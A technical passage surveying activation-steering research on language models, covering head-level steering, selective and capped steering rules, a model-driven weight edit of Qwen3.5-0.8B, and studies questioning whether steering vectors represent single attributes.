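To check what the heads do, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero while using a system prompt to elicit the trait. They began with the three heads in layer 20 of Qwen and continued with high-scoring heads in two other layers. The trait score dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Removing random heads did not have this effect.

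They then compared five places to steer: the residual stream after the attention step, the residual stream after the feed-forward step, the whole attention output, the three heads, and the three heads plus the heads that work against the trait. Varying the strength at each place gives a curve of trait score against coherence. For every coherence level from 80 to the highest level that all five places could reach, they took each place's best trait score at that coherence or better, then averaged these scores for each place.

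This comparison at equal coherence addresses the same question as one at equal attribute strength. Steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama, counting amplification and suppression of each trait separately. For adding humour to Qwen, it averaged 60.7, compared with 29.6 for the better of the two residual-stream locations. Steering the opposing heads as well lowered the score to 41.1, although the researchers had expected that it might protect coherence.

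Of the methods in this section, this one has the best evidence for a real improvement in the trade-off. The exceptions on Llama all came from amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the residual stream after the attention step worked best. For hallucination, steering there scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for steering the three heads. Amplifying these traits through the heads also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, such heads appeared in several layers instead of one, so finding and steering them may get harder as models grow.

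### Moving only the states that fall short

A rule can also choose its targets by looking at the hidden state. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, fitted a linear classifier to honest and dishonest answers and used its weights, scaled to length 1, as the direction $\hat v$. On Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the study, this was almost the same direction as the difference of means. The classifier also supplies a boundary $m$ between the two kinds of answer. For a state with projection $\rho=h\cdot\hat v$, the three rules are:

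- **Uniform:** add $\alpha v$ to every state, where $v$ is $\hat v$ multiplied by the gap between the average projections of honest and dishonest answers.
- **Target:** if $\rho<m$, move the state to the projection $\mu^++\alpha\sigma^+$, where $\mu^+$ and $\sigma^+$ are the mean and standard deviation for honest answers.
- **Mirror:** if $\rho<m$, add $2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v$. With $\alpha=1$, this reflects the state across the boundary.

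The target and mirror rules leave states above the boundary unchanged. Suppose the boundary is at 0, honest answers have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and dishonest answers have mean −2. The table shows where each rule moves three states, first at mild strengths and then at the strengths Herbster and colleagues chose for honesty.

| Rule | Strength | From −3 | From −0.5 | From 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
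| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Target | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mirror | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Uniform | 4 | 13 | 15.5 | 17 |
| Target | 36 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Mirror | 4 | 21 | 3.5 | 1 |

At the chosen strengths, both selective rules push a state toward a target 36 standard deviations beyond the honest mean, rather than just back into the honest range. This is less extreme than it sounds because the standard deviation comes from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. The push is still strong, but it applies to a limited number of tokens. Over the first 50 tokens of an answer, the average displacement toward honesty was about a third of what uniform steering produced.

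#### No gain in coherence at equal strength

In the experiments, a system prompt instructed the model to behave badly, and steering had to undo this. In the honesty test, the model played an assistant that had made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the prompt told it to deflect questions about it. In the compassion test, the prompt made the model cold toward a distressed user. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. For each rule, the researchers picked the settings with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90 percent of normal coherence.

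| Steering | Positions | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, good prompt | – | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| None, bad prompt | – | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Uniform | All | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Target | All | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Mirror | All | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |
| Uniform | Answer only | 38 | 91 | 62 | 93 |
| Target | Answer only | 42 | 89 | 62 | 94 |
| Mirror | Answer only | 42 | 91 | 62 | 94 |

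Steering the prompt as well as the answer nearly doubles honesty, presumably because it changes the keys and values through which the bad instruction influences the answer.

The selective rules don't improve single answers much. For honesty, the uniform and target rules have almost the same trait score and coherence, while the mirror rule scores lower on honesty at the same coherence. For compassion with all positions steered, coherence rises from 87 to 95 as compassion falls from 78 to 71, possibly because the mirror rule steers less. The last three rows compare the rules at equal strength. All three score 62 for compassion, and their coherence differs by one point.

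#### Where the selective rules help

At its chosen settings, uniform steering lowered Llama's scores on unrelated tasks, namely MMLU and two tests of general answers, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The mirror rule preserved these abilities best. The target rule preserved them when steering toward compassion but not toward honesty. In the honesty case, the states of many tokens in ordinary prompts lie near or below the boundary. The target rule moves every state below the boundary the full distance, while the mirror rule barely moves those just below it.

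Such a rule is meant to reduce steering on unrelated text. Dalili and colleagues got similar protection from the gate in COBRAS, so developers can apparently add this protection to quite different steering methods.

The other advantage appears in longer conversations. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 five-turn conversations about concealed failures and 40 ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, with a second copy of the model playing the user. All three rules restored honesty and compassion. The model repeated earlier sentences and phrases most under uniform steering and least under the mirror rule. In the compassion conversations, coherence declined over the ten turns only with uniform steering. Since every rule restored the traits, the difference in repetition is probably not due to a weaker effect on them.

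### Capping a projection at the edge of its normal range

Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), acts only when a projection leaves its normal range. It needs no separate push, only the clamping step:

$$h'=h+\big(\operatorname{clamp}(\rho,a,b)-\rho\big)\,\hat v,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the limits of the range. If the lower limit in the honesty example were −1, a state at −3 would move to −1, while states at −0.5 and 1 would stay where they are.

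Capping moves a state just outside the range only slightly, whereas the target rule can send two nearly identical states on either side of the boundary to very different places. If every projection stays within the limits, capping leaves the model's output unchanged.

Capping can stop a model from drifting into an unusual state, but it can't make ordinary text more formal or more about carrots, because the states behind ordinary text are already within the limits. How much it protects also depends on how wide the limits are. Wide limits rarely change a state, so a small loss of fluency means little without a measurement of how much unwanted behaviour remains.

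### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a smaller model

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported an edit to a model's weights that may amount to steering. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, names them as Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a Python environment in which it could read and change the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tends to get stuck in loops when it reasons. Astra could also run the small model on practice problems, for up to 50 rounds. Astra used no gradients or training.

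Astra traced the loops to a direction that the feed-forward steps of layers 15 and 19 keep writing into the residual stream. It weakened this signal by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent of the total.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
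| MATH-500 answers cut off at 32,768 tokens | 93% | 33.1% |

A Russian report, *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), adds that the text generation settings were the same before and after the edit.

The MIT researchers use the term weight-space programming for their approach, in which one model directly reads and rewrites another's weights. In a reply, Wang and colleagues describe the result as steering, because the edit is equivalent to adding a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the hidden state.

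The algebra for the simplest edit of this kind shows why the two descriptions are compatible. A feed-forward step ends by multiplying an internal vector $a$ by a matrix $W$ and adding the result to the residual stream. To remove a share $c$ of whatever the step writes along a direction $u$ of length 1, one can replace $W$ with $W-c\,uu^\top W$. The output then changes by

$$-c\,(u^\top Wa)\,u.$$

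The edit changes the layer's output only along $u$, in proportion to the output's original component in that direction. Its strength therefore adapts to the text without a threshold, and it adds no generation time because it is built into the weights.

The usual trade-off between attribute and fluency doesn't apply here, because the attribute to be removed is itself a failure of fluency. The gain in mathematics seems to come from answers that now finish. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the same procedure raised the MATH-500 score only from 6.8 to 7.7 percent. The better IFEval score may have the same cause, so it is weak evidence about side effects on text that was fine before. Comparing the method with subtracting the same direction at a constant strength, and with a plain repetition penalty, would show whether the adaptive strength matters.

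Fazl Barez, an Oxford AI researcher who was not involved, said in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments in which people made such edits.

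## Whether a direction belongs to one attribute

Researchers usually name a steering vector, such as a wedding vector or a toxicity vector, after the texts that produced it, but the direction may not belong to the named attribute. If it did, a longer push should give more of the attribute, and adding a second vector should add a second attribute. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples to both expectations.

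He took the two expectations from a July 2024 update by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. "Intensity as scaling" means the length of a feature's vector reflects how strongly the feature is present, or the model's confidence that it is. "Composition as addition" means the model represents several features at once by summing their vectors, so informal feedback would be represented by the vector for feedback plus the vector for an informal style.

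### One direction at four strengths

Hewitt did not subtract means. He fitted his vectors by gradient descent, with an objective that raises the likelihood of example answers and, like Plug and Play Language Models, includes a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For four tasks that share one vector, an objective of this kind has the general form

$$\min_{v}\ \sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big[-\log p\big(y_i\mid x_i;\,h+\alpha_i v\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_i\Big],$$

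where $x_i$ is a prompt for task $i$, $y_i$ is an answer of the desired kind, $\alpha_i$ is that task's steering strength and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

One task tested negative sentiment. The model was asked, for example, to write a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and another language model judged whether the answer was negative. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in earlier work but switched because ordinary answers are already slightly positive.

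Experiments on common language models produced a single vector that steers for four different tasks, each at only one of four strengths. Increasing the strength therefore replaces one behaviour with another instead of intensifying it.

This is possible because the later layers can respond very differently to different points on the same line. Let $s$ be the distance of a hidden state along $v$, and let $r(x)$ equal $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, as in many feed-forward steps. The combination

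$$r(s-1)-2\,r(s-2)+r(s-3)$$

is zero up to a distance of 1, rises to 1 at a distance of 2, and is zero again from 3 onward. A network with four such bumps at different distances could respond in four different ways to one direction. A steering vector also has thousands of adjustable entries, which gives gradient descent a lot of freedom to find a line through four suitable regions.

### Two vectors with an unrelated sum

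In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task. Their sum selectively steers for a third, unrelated task. If adding the vectors combined their effects, the sum would produce text with both of the original attributes.

Combining two maps also worked poorly in the LinEAS experiments, but only because the two concepts seldom appeared together in the output. Hewitt's sum instead reliably produces something else.

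He describes the results as evidence of highly nonlinear processing. Part of the pattern could also arise in a model whose scores are linear, because raising one attribute's probability lowers the probability of the others. Suppose each task corresponds to one possible next word, and all three words start equally likely. The table shows how much each vector adds to each word's score.

| Vector added | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
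|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | +6 | −6 | +4 |
| $v_2$ | −6 | +6 | +4 |
| $v_1+v_2$ | 0 | 0 | +8 |

After the softmax, $v_1$ makes word 1 about seven times as likely as word 3, and $v_2$ makes word 2 about seven times as likely as word 3. Adding the two vectors cancels their effects on words 1 and 2, and word 3 becomes about 3,000 times as likely as either. Changing the strength can have a similar result, since different tokens reach their highest probability at different strengths even in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

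In this example every word has its own direction, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. $v_1$ steers toward word 1, but it isn't that word's direction, because it also contains a good deal of word 3's direction. It is unclear how much of Hewitt's result competition can explain. Attributes of whole texts compete less than single words do, since a text can be negative and have another attribute too.

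Under either explanation, a direction's effect can depend on its length and on which other vectors are added. So a developer who has tested two vectors separately, each at one strength, still needs to test them at other strengths and together.

### Optimised vectors and differences of means

Hewitt optimised his vectors to behave this way, so his experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not that a difference of means behaves this way. Two sets of texts completely determine a difference of means, and the calculation doesn't search for strengths at which the behaviour changes.

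*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) makes the same distinction between methods. It classifies the difference of means as optimisation-free, whereas reference-free preference steering trains a vector so that the model prefers an answer with the concept to a neutral one. The same vector is also trained to suppress the concept, and the steering factor determines which answer the model should prefer. The vector therefore already learns different behaviours for different steering factors, though these behaviours promote or suppress one concept rather than perform four unrelated tasks.

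Hewitt anticipates the objection that his vectors are unnatural. He sees no reason to consider a difference of means more natural, since an average of high-dimensional hidden states is also an odd object. He also argues that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving quality. In AxBench, the trained vector ReFT-r1 clearly beat the difference of means, which supports his claim about performance. But good steering doesn't show that a vector belongs to the attribute, because training may raise the score by exploiting whatever the later layers respond to.

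He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define naturalness formally. One possible definition is closeness to the hidden states that occur in real text. At a strength of up to 1, adding a difference of means moves the average source state no farther than the average target state. At a strength of 3, which some of Makarov's experiments use, the average state moves well past the target mean, so this argument for naturalness no longer applies.

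Hewitt concedes that additive steering and linear probes work well, and that his constructions don't rule out some truly linear directions. He concludes that linearity isn't dependable enough for safety work, and that researchers should put their effort into strong evaluations. Vectors computed from data can also behave regularly, as Bigelow and colleagues showed with a sigmoid that held within a limited range of steering strengths.

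### The same vector on different inputs

The best-documented problem with vectors computed from data is that their effect varies from input to input. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), an early large test of Contrastive Activation Addition, found wide variation for every behaviour studied. On some inputs, the vector produced the opposite of the intended behaviour.

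An average can hide the questions on which a steering vector has the opposite of its intended effect. If a vector raises the probability of the desired answer by 0.3 on 70 percent of the questions and lowers it by 0.2 on the rest, the average gain is 0.15, and the method appears to work in a table that reports only averages.

Tan and colleagues also found that models were easier to steer toward answers in a certain position or with a certain token, regardless of what the answers meant. A vector with such a bias may work partly because of the question format. They conclude that in many cases the vector may not correspond to the intended concept at all.

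In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared steering vectors computed from seven types of prompt. All seven types had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the one intended. None clearly outperformed the others.

Two properties of the examples predicted how well steering worked. The first is how similar in direction the differences between paired examples are. If three pairs have the differences (3,1), (3,0) and (3,−1), their mean is (3,0), and each difference points in nearly the same direction as the mean. The differences (5,4), (5,−4) and (−1,0) have the same mean, but the last one points the opposite way. For inputs like that pair, adding the mean moves the hidden state away from the attribute.

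The second property is how well the target and source states separate. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes a measure of this, the discriminability index. It projects the states of both sets onto the line through their means and, in its usual form, divides the distance between the projected means by the typical spread:

$$d'=\frac{m_T-m_S}{\sqrt{(s_T^2+s_S^2)/2}}.$$

Here $m_T$ and $m_S$ are the means of the projections, and $s_T$ and $s_S$ their standard deviations. If the projections follow bell curves with equal spread, about 2 percent of each set falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the means when $d'$ is 4, and about 31 percent when $d'$ is 1. A developer can compute both predictors before generating any text. Braun and colleagues think their results suggest that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

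### Different vectors with the same effect

The seven prompt types also produced vectors that often pointed in different directions, but none steered clearly better than the rest, so the data for an attribute don't single out one vector. In 2024, a researcher who writes on LessWrong as jacob g w reported a more extreme case, in which several steering vectors, all at right angles to each other, triggered very similar behaviour.

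Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain how this can happen. For a small shift, the change in the model's output is approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivative of every output with respect to every entry of the hidden state. If $Jv_0=0$ for some vector $v_0$, then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv,$$

and no test of the output can distinguish $v$ from $v+v_0$.

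Suppose the output is the sum of two entries, so $J=(1\;\;1)$. Adding either (3,0) or (0,3) raises the output by 3, even though the two vectors are at right angles. Adding their difference, (−3,3), has no effect on the output.

Real models satisfy this condition less exactly. $J$ changes with the prompt, but Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they produce the same outputs for every prompt and strength. The argument also relies on a linear approximation, which Hewitt's experiments show can fail badly at larger strengths, so two vectors with the same effect at one strength may have different effects at another. In practice, though, it is enough for $v_0$ to have almost no effect for the prompts and strengths that matter.

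### Steering one value and shifting others

A vector can also change attributes other than the intended one. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, using four values that matter in answers to climate questions: accuracy, technical and economic concerns, social justice, and duties to future generations. For each value, they subtracted the mean hidden state under a neutral prompt from the mean under a persona prompt that emphasises the value, then scaled the result to length 1.

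These directions overlapped heavily. On Llama 3.1 8B, the cosines between directions from this method and two related ones were 0.70 to 0.85. At a cosine of 0.8, a push of length 1 along one direction also moves 0.8 along the other.

Some of the overlap may come from the source set. All four differences subtract the same neutral mean, so they all include whatever a persona prompt changes in general, such as making the answer more opinionated. Using the other personas as the source set would presumably remove much of this shared part.

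#### The inverse matrix of overlaps

Pan and colleagues keep the vectors and correct the amounts. Let $d_1,\dots,d_K$ be the directions, $w_j$ the desired push along $d_j$, and $G$ the matrix of overlaps, with $G_{jk}=d_j\cdot d_k$. Adding $\sum_k c_k d_k$ to the hidden state pushes it along $d_j$ by

$$d_j\cdot\sum_k c_k d_k=(Gc)_j.$$

Ordinary steering sets $c=w$, which gives $Gw$ instead of $w$. The correction sets $c=G^{-1}w$, so the push is $GG^{-1}w=w$, exactly as requested.

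Take $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(0.8,0.6)$, whose cosine is 0.8. To move only along the first direction, $w$ is (1,0), and the correction gives

$$c=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}2.78\\-2.22\end{pmatrix}.$$

The resulting vector, $2.78\,d_1-2.22\,d_2$, is (1,−1.33). Its projection is 1 onto $d_1$ and 0 onto $d_2$. But it is 1.67 times as long as $d_1$, so moving the hidden state the same distance along $d_1$ requires a larger overall change. The vector gets longer as $d_1$ and $d_2$ become more similar.

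#### Results on climate questions

In the main test, Pan and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B toward one value at a time on 200 questions. A judge model compared each steered answer with the unsteered one and picked whichever emphasized a given value more, so a win rate of 50 percent for the steered answers means no change. The net effect is the win rate for the target value minus the average win rate for the other three.

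| Steering | Target value | Other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Difference of means, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |
| Probe weights | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 points |
| Each value at its own layer | 50.6% | 49.1% | 1.5 points |

The correction more than doubled the net effect. It raised median perplexity by only 0.19 over uncorrected steering and left judged fluency essentially unchanged.

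The figures fit the geometric explanation less well than Pan and colleagues suggest. In their table, uncorrected steering leaves the other values at almost exactly 50 percent despite the large overlaps, although they write that it raises all values about equally. The correction should not change the other values, but they fall to 42.9 percent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from suppressing the other values rather than expressing the target more strongly. The other values may have fallen because answers were limited to 256 tokens, so more text about one value left less room for the rest.

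Spillover was clearer when more values were involved. With eight or ten, the net effect of uncorrected steering was about −3.5 points, meaning the other values gained more than the target. The correction raised it to 9.0 points with eight values and 6.7 with ten. In one example of spillover, a model steered toward accuracy was asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation, and it wrote about cost savings and property value. With the correction, it suggested checking the walls, taking photographs and measuring the insulation's R-value.

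The correction can't create an effect that a direction lacks. For duties to future generations, the judge preferred the corrected answers in only 48.8 percent of comparisons, slightly below chance. On Llama 3.1 8B, the net effect rose only from 1.0 to 3.4 points. On the smaller model, an instruction to emphasise the value had a net effect of 16.9 points, which was not significantly different from that of corrected steering. Combining the two gave a net effect of 27.7 points.

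### Reading, steering and use

Researchers often conflate three claims about a direction: that a classifier can predict the attribute from it, that adding it changes the attribute in the text, and that the model uses it to represent the attribute.

As the experiments with Inference-Time Intervention showed, the best directions for reading and steering can differ. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that a classifier trained from near-zero weights starts out close to the difference of means. At zero weights, a logistic classifier gives every example a probability of one half, so with equally large sets its first step is proportional to

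$$\sum_{\text{target}}h-\sum_{\text{source}}h,$$

which points along the difference of means. Later steps improve the classification and may turn the weights away from that direction, especially when there are few examples.

In the climate study, the probes recognised the values fairly well, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.77. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe weights were almost at right angles to the differences of means, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09. Pan and colleagues call the probe directions "causally inert". Yet in their table, probe weights steer the smaller model as well as uncorrected differences of means do. If the angles are similar in that model, this result is better evidence that quite different vectors can have the same effect than that probe directions are inert.

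An experiment has to interfere with what the model does on its own to show that the model itself uses a direction. Izawa and colleagues did this by switching off attention heads, and the drop in trait scores suggests that the model was using those heads to express the traits. Steering the model successfully by adding a vector isn't enough to show this. Hewitt's vectors steer reliably, but a direction that produces four behaviours at four lengths is unlikely to be the model's own representation of all four.

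Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether ordinary steering vectors contain the features that a sparse autoencoder finds for the same concepts. The test covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. For each steering vector, Shukla checked whether the matching feature was among the vector's 20 strongest features. The match rate was at most 0.4 percent and was not significantly above chance for any combination of method and layer.

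So a vector can change how often a concept appears without containing the autoencoder's feature for it. But the autoencoder is an uncertain reference, because it is itself the result of an optimisation, and its features steered worse than differences of means on AxBench. The two methods give different directions for the same concept, and this mismatch does not show which direction, if either, matches what the model uses.
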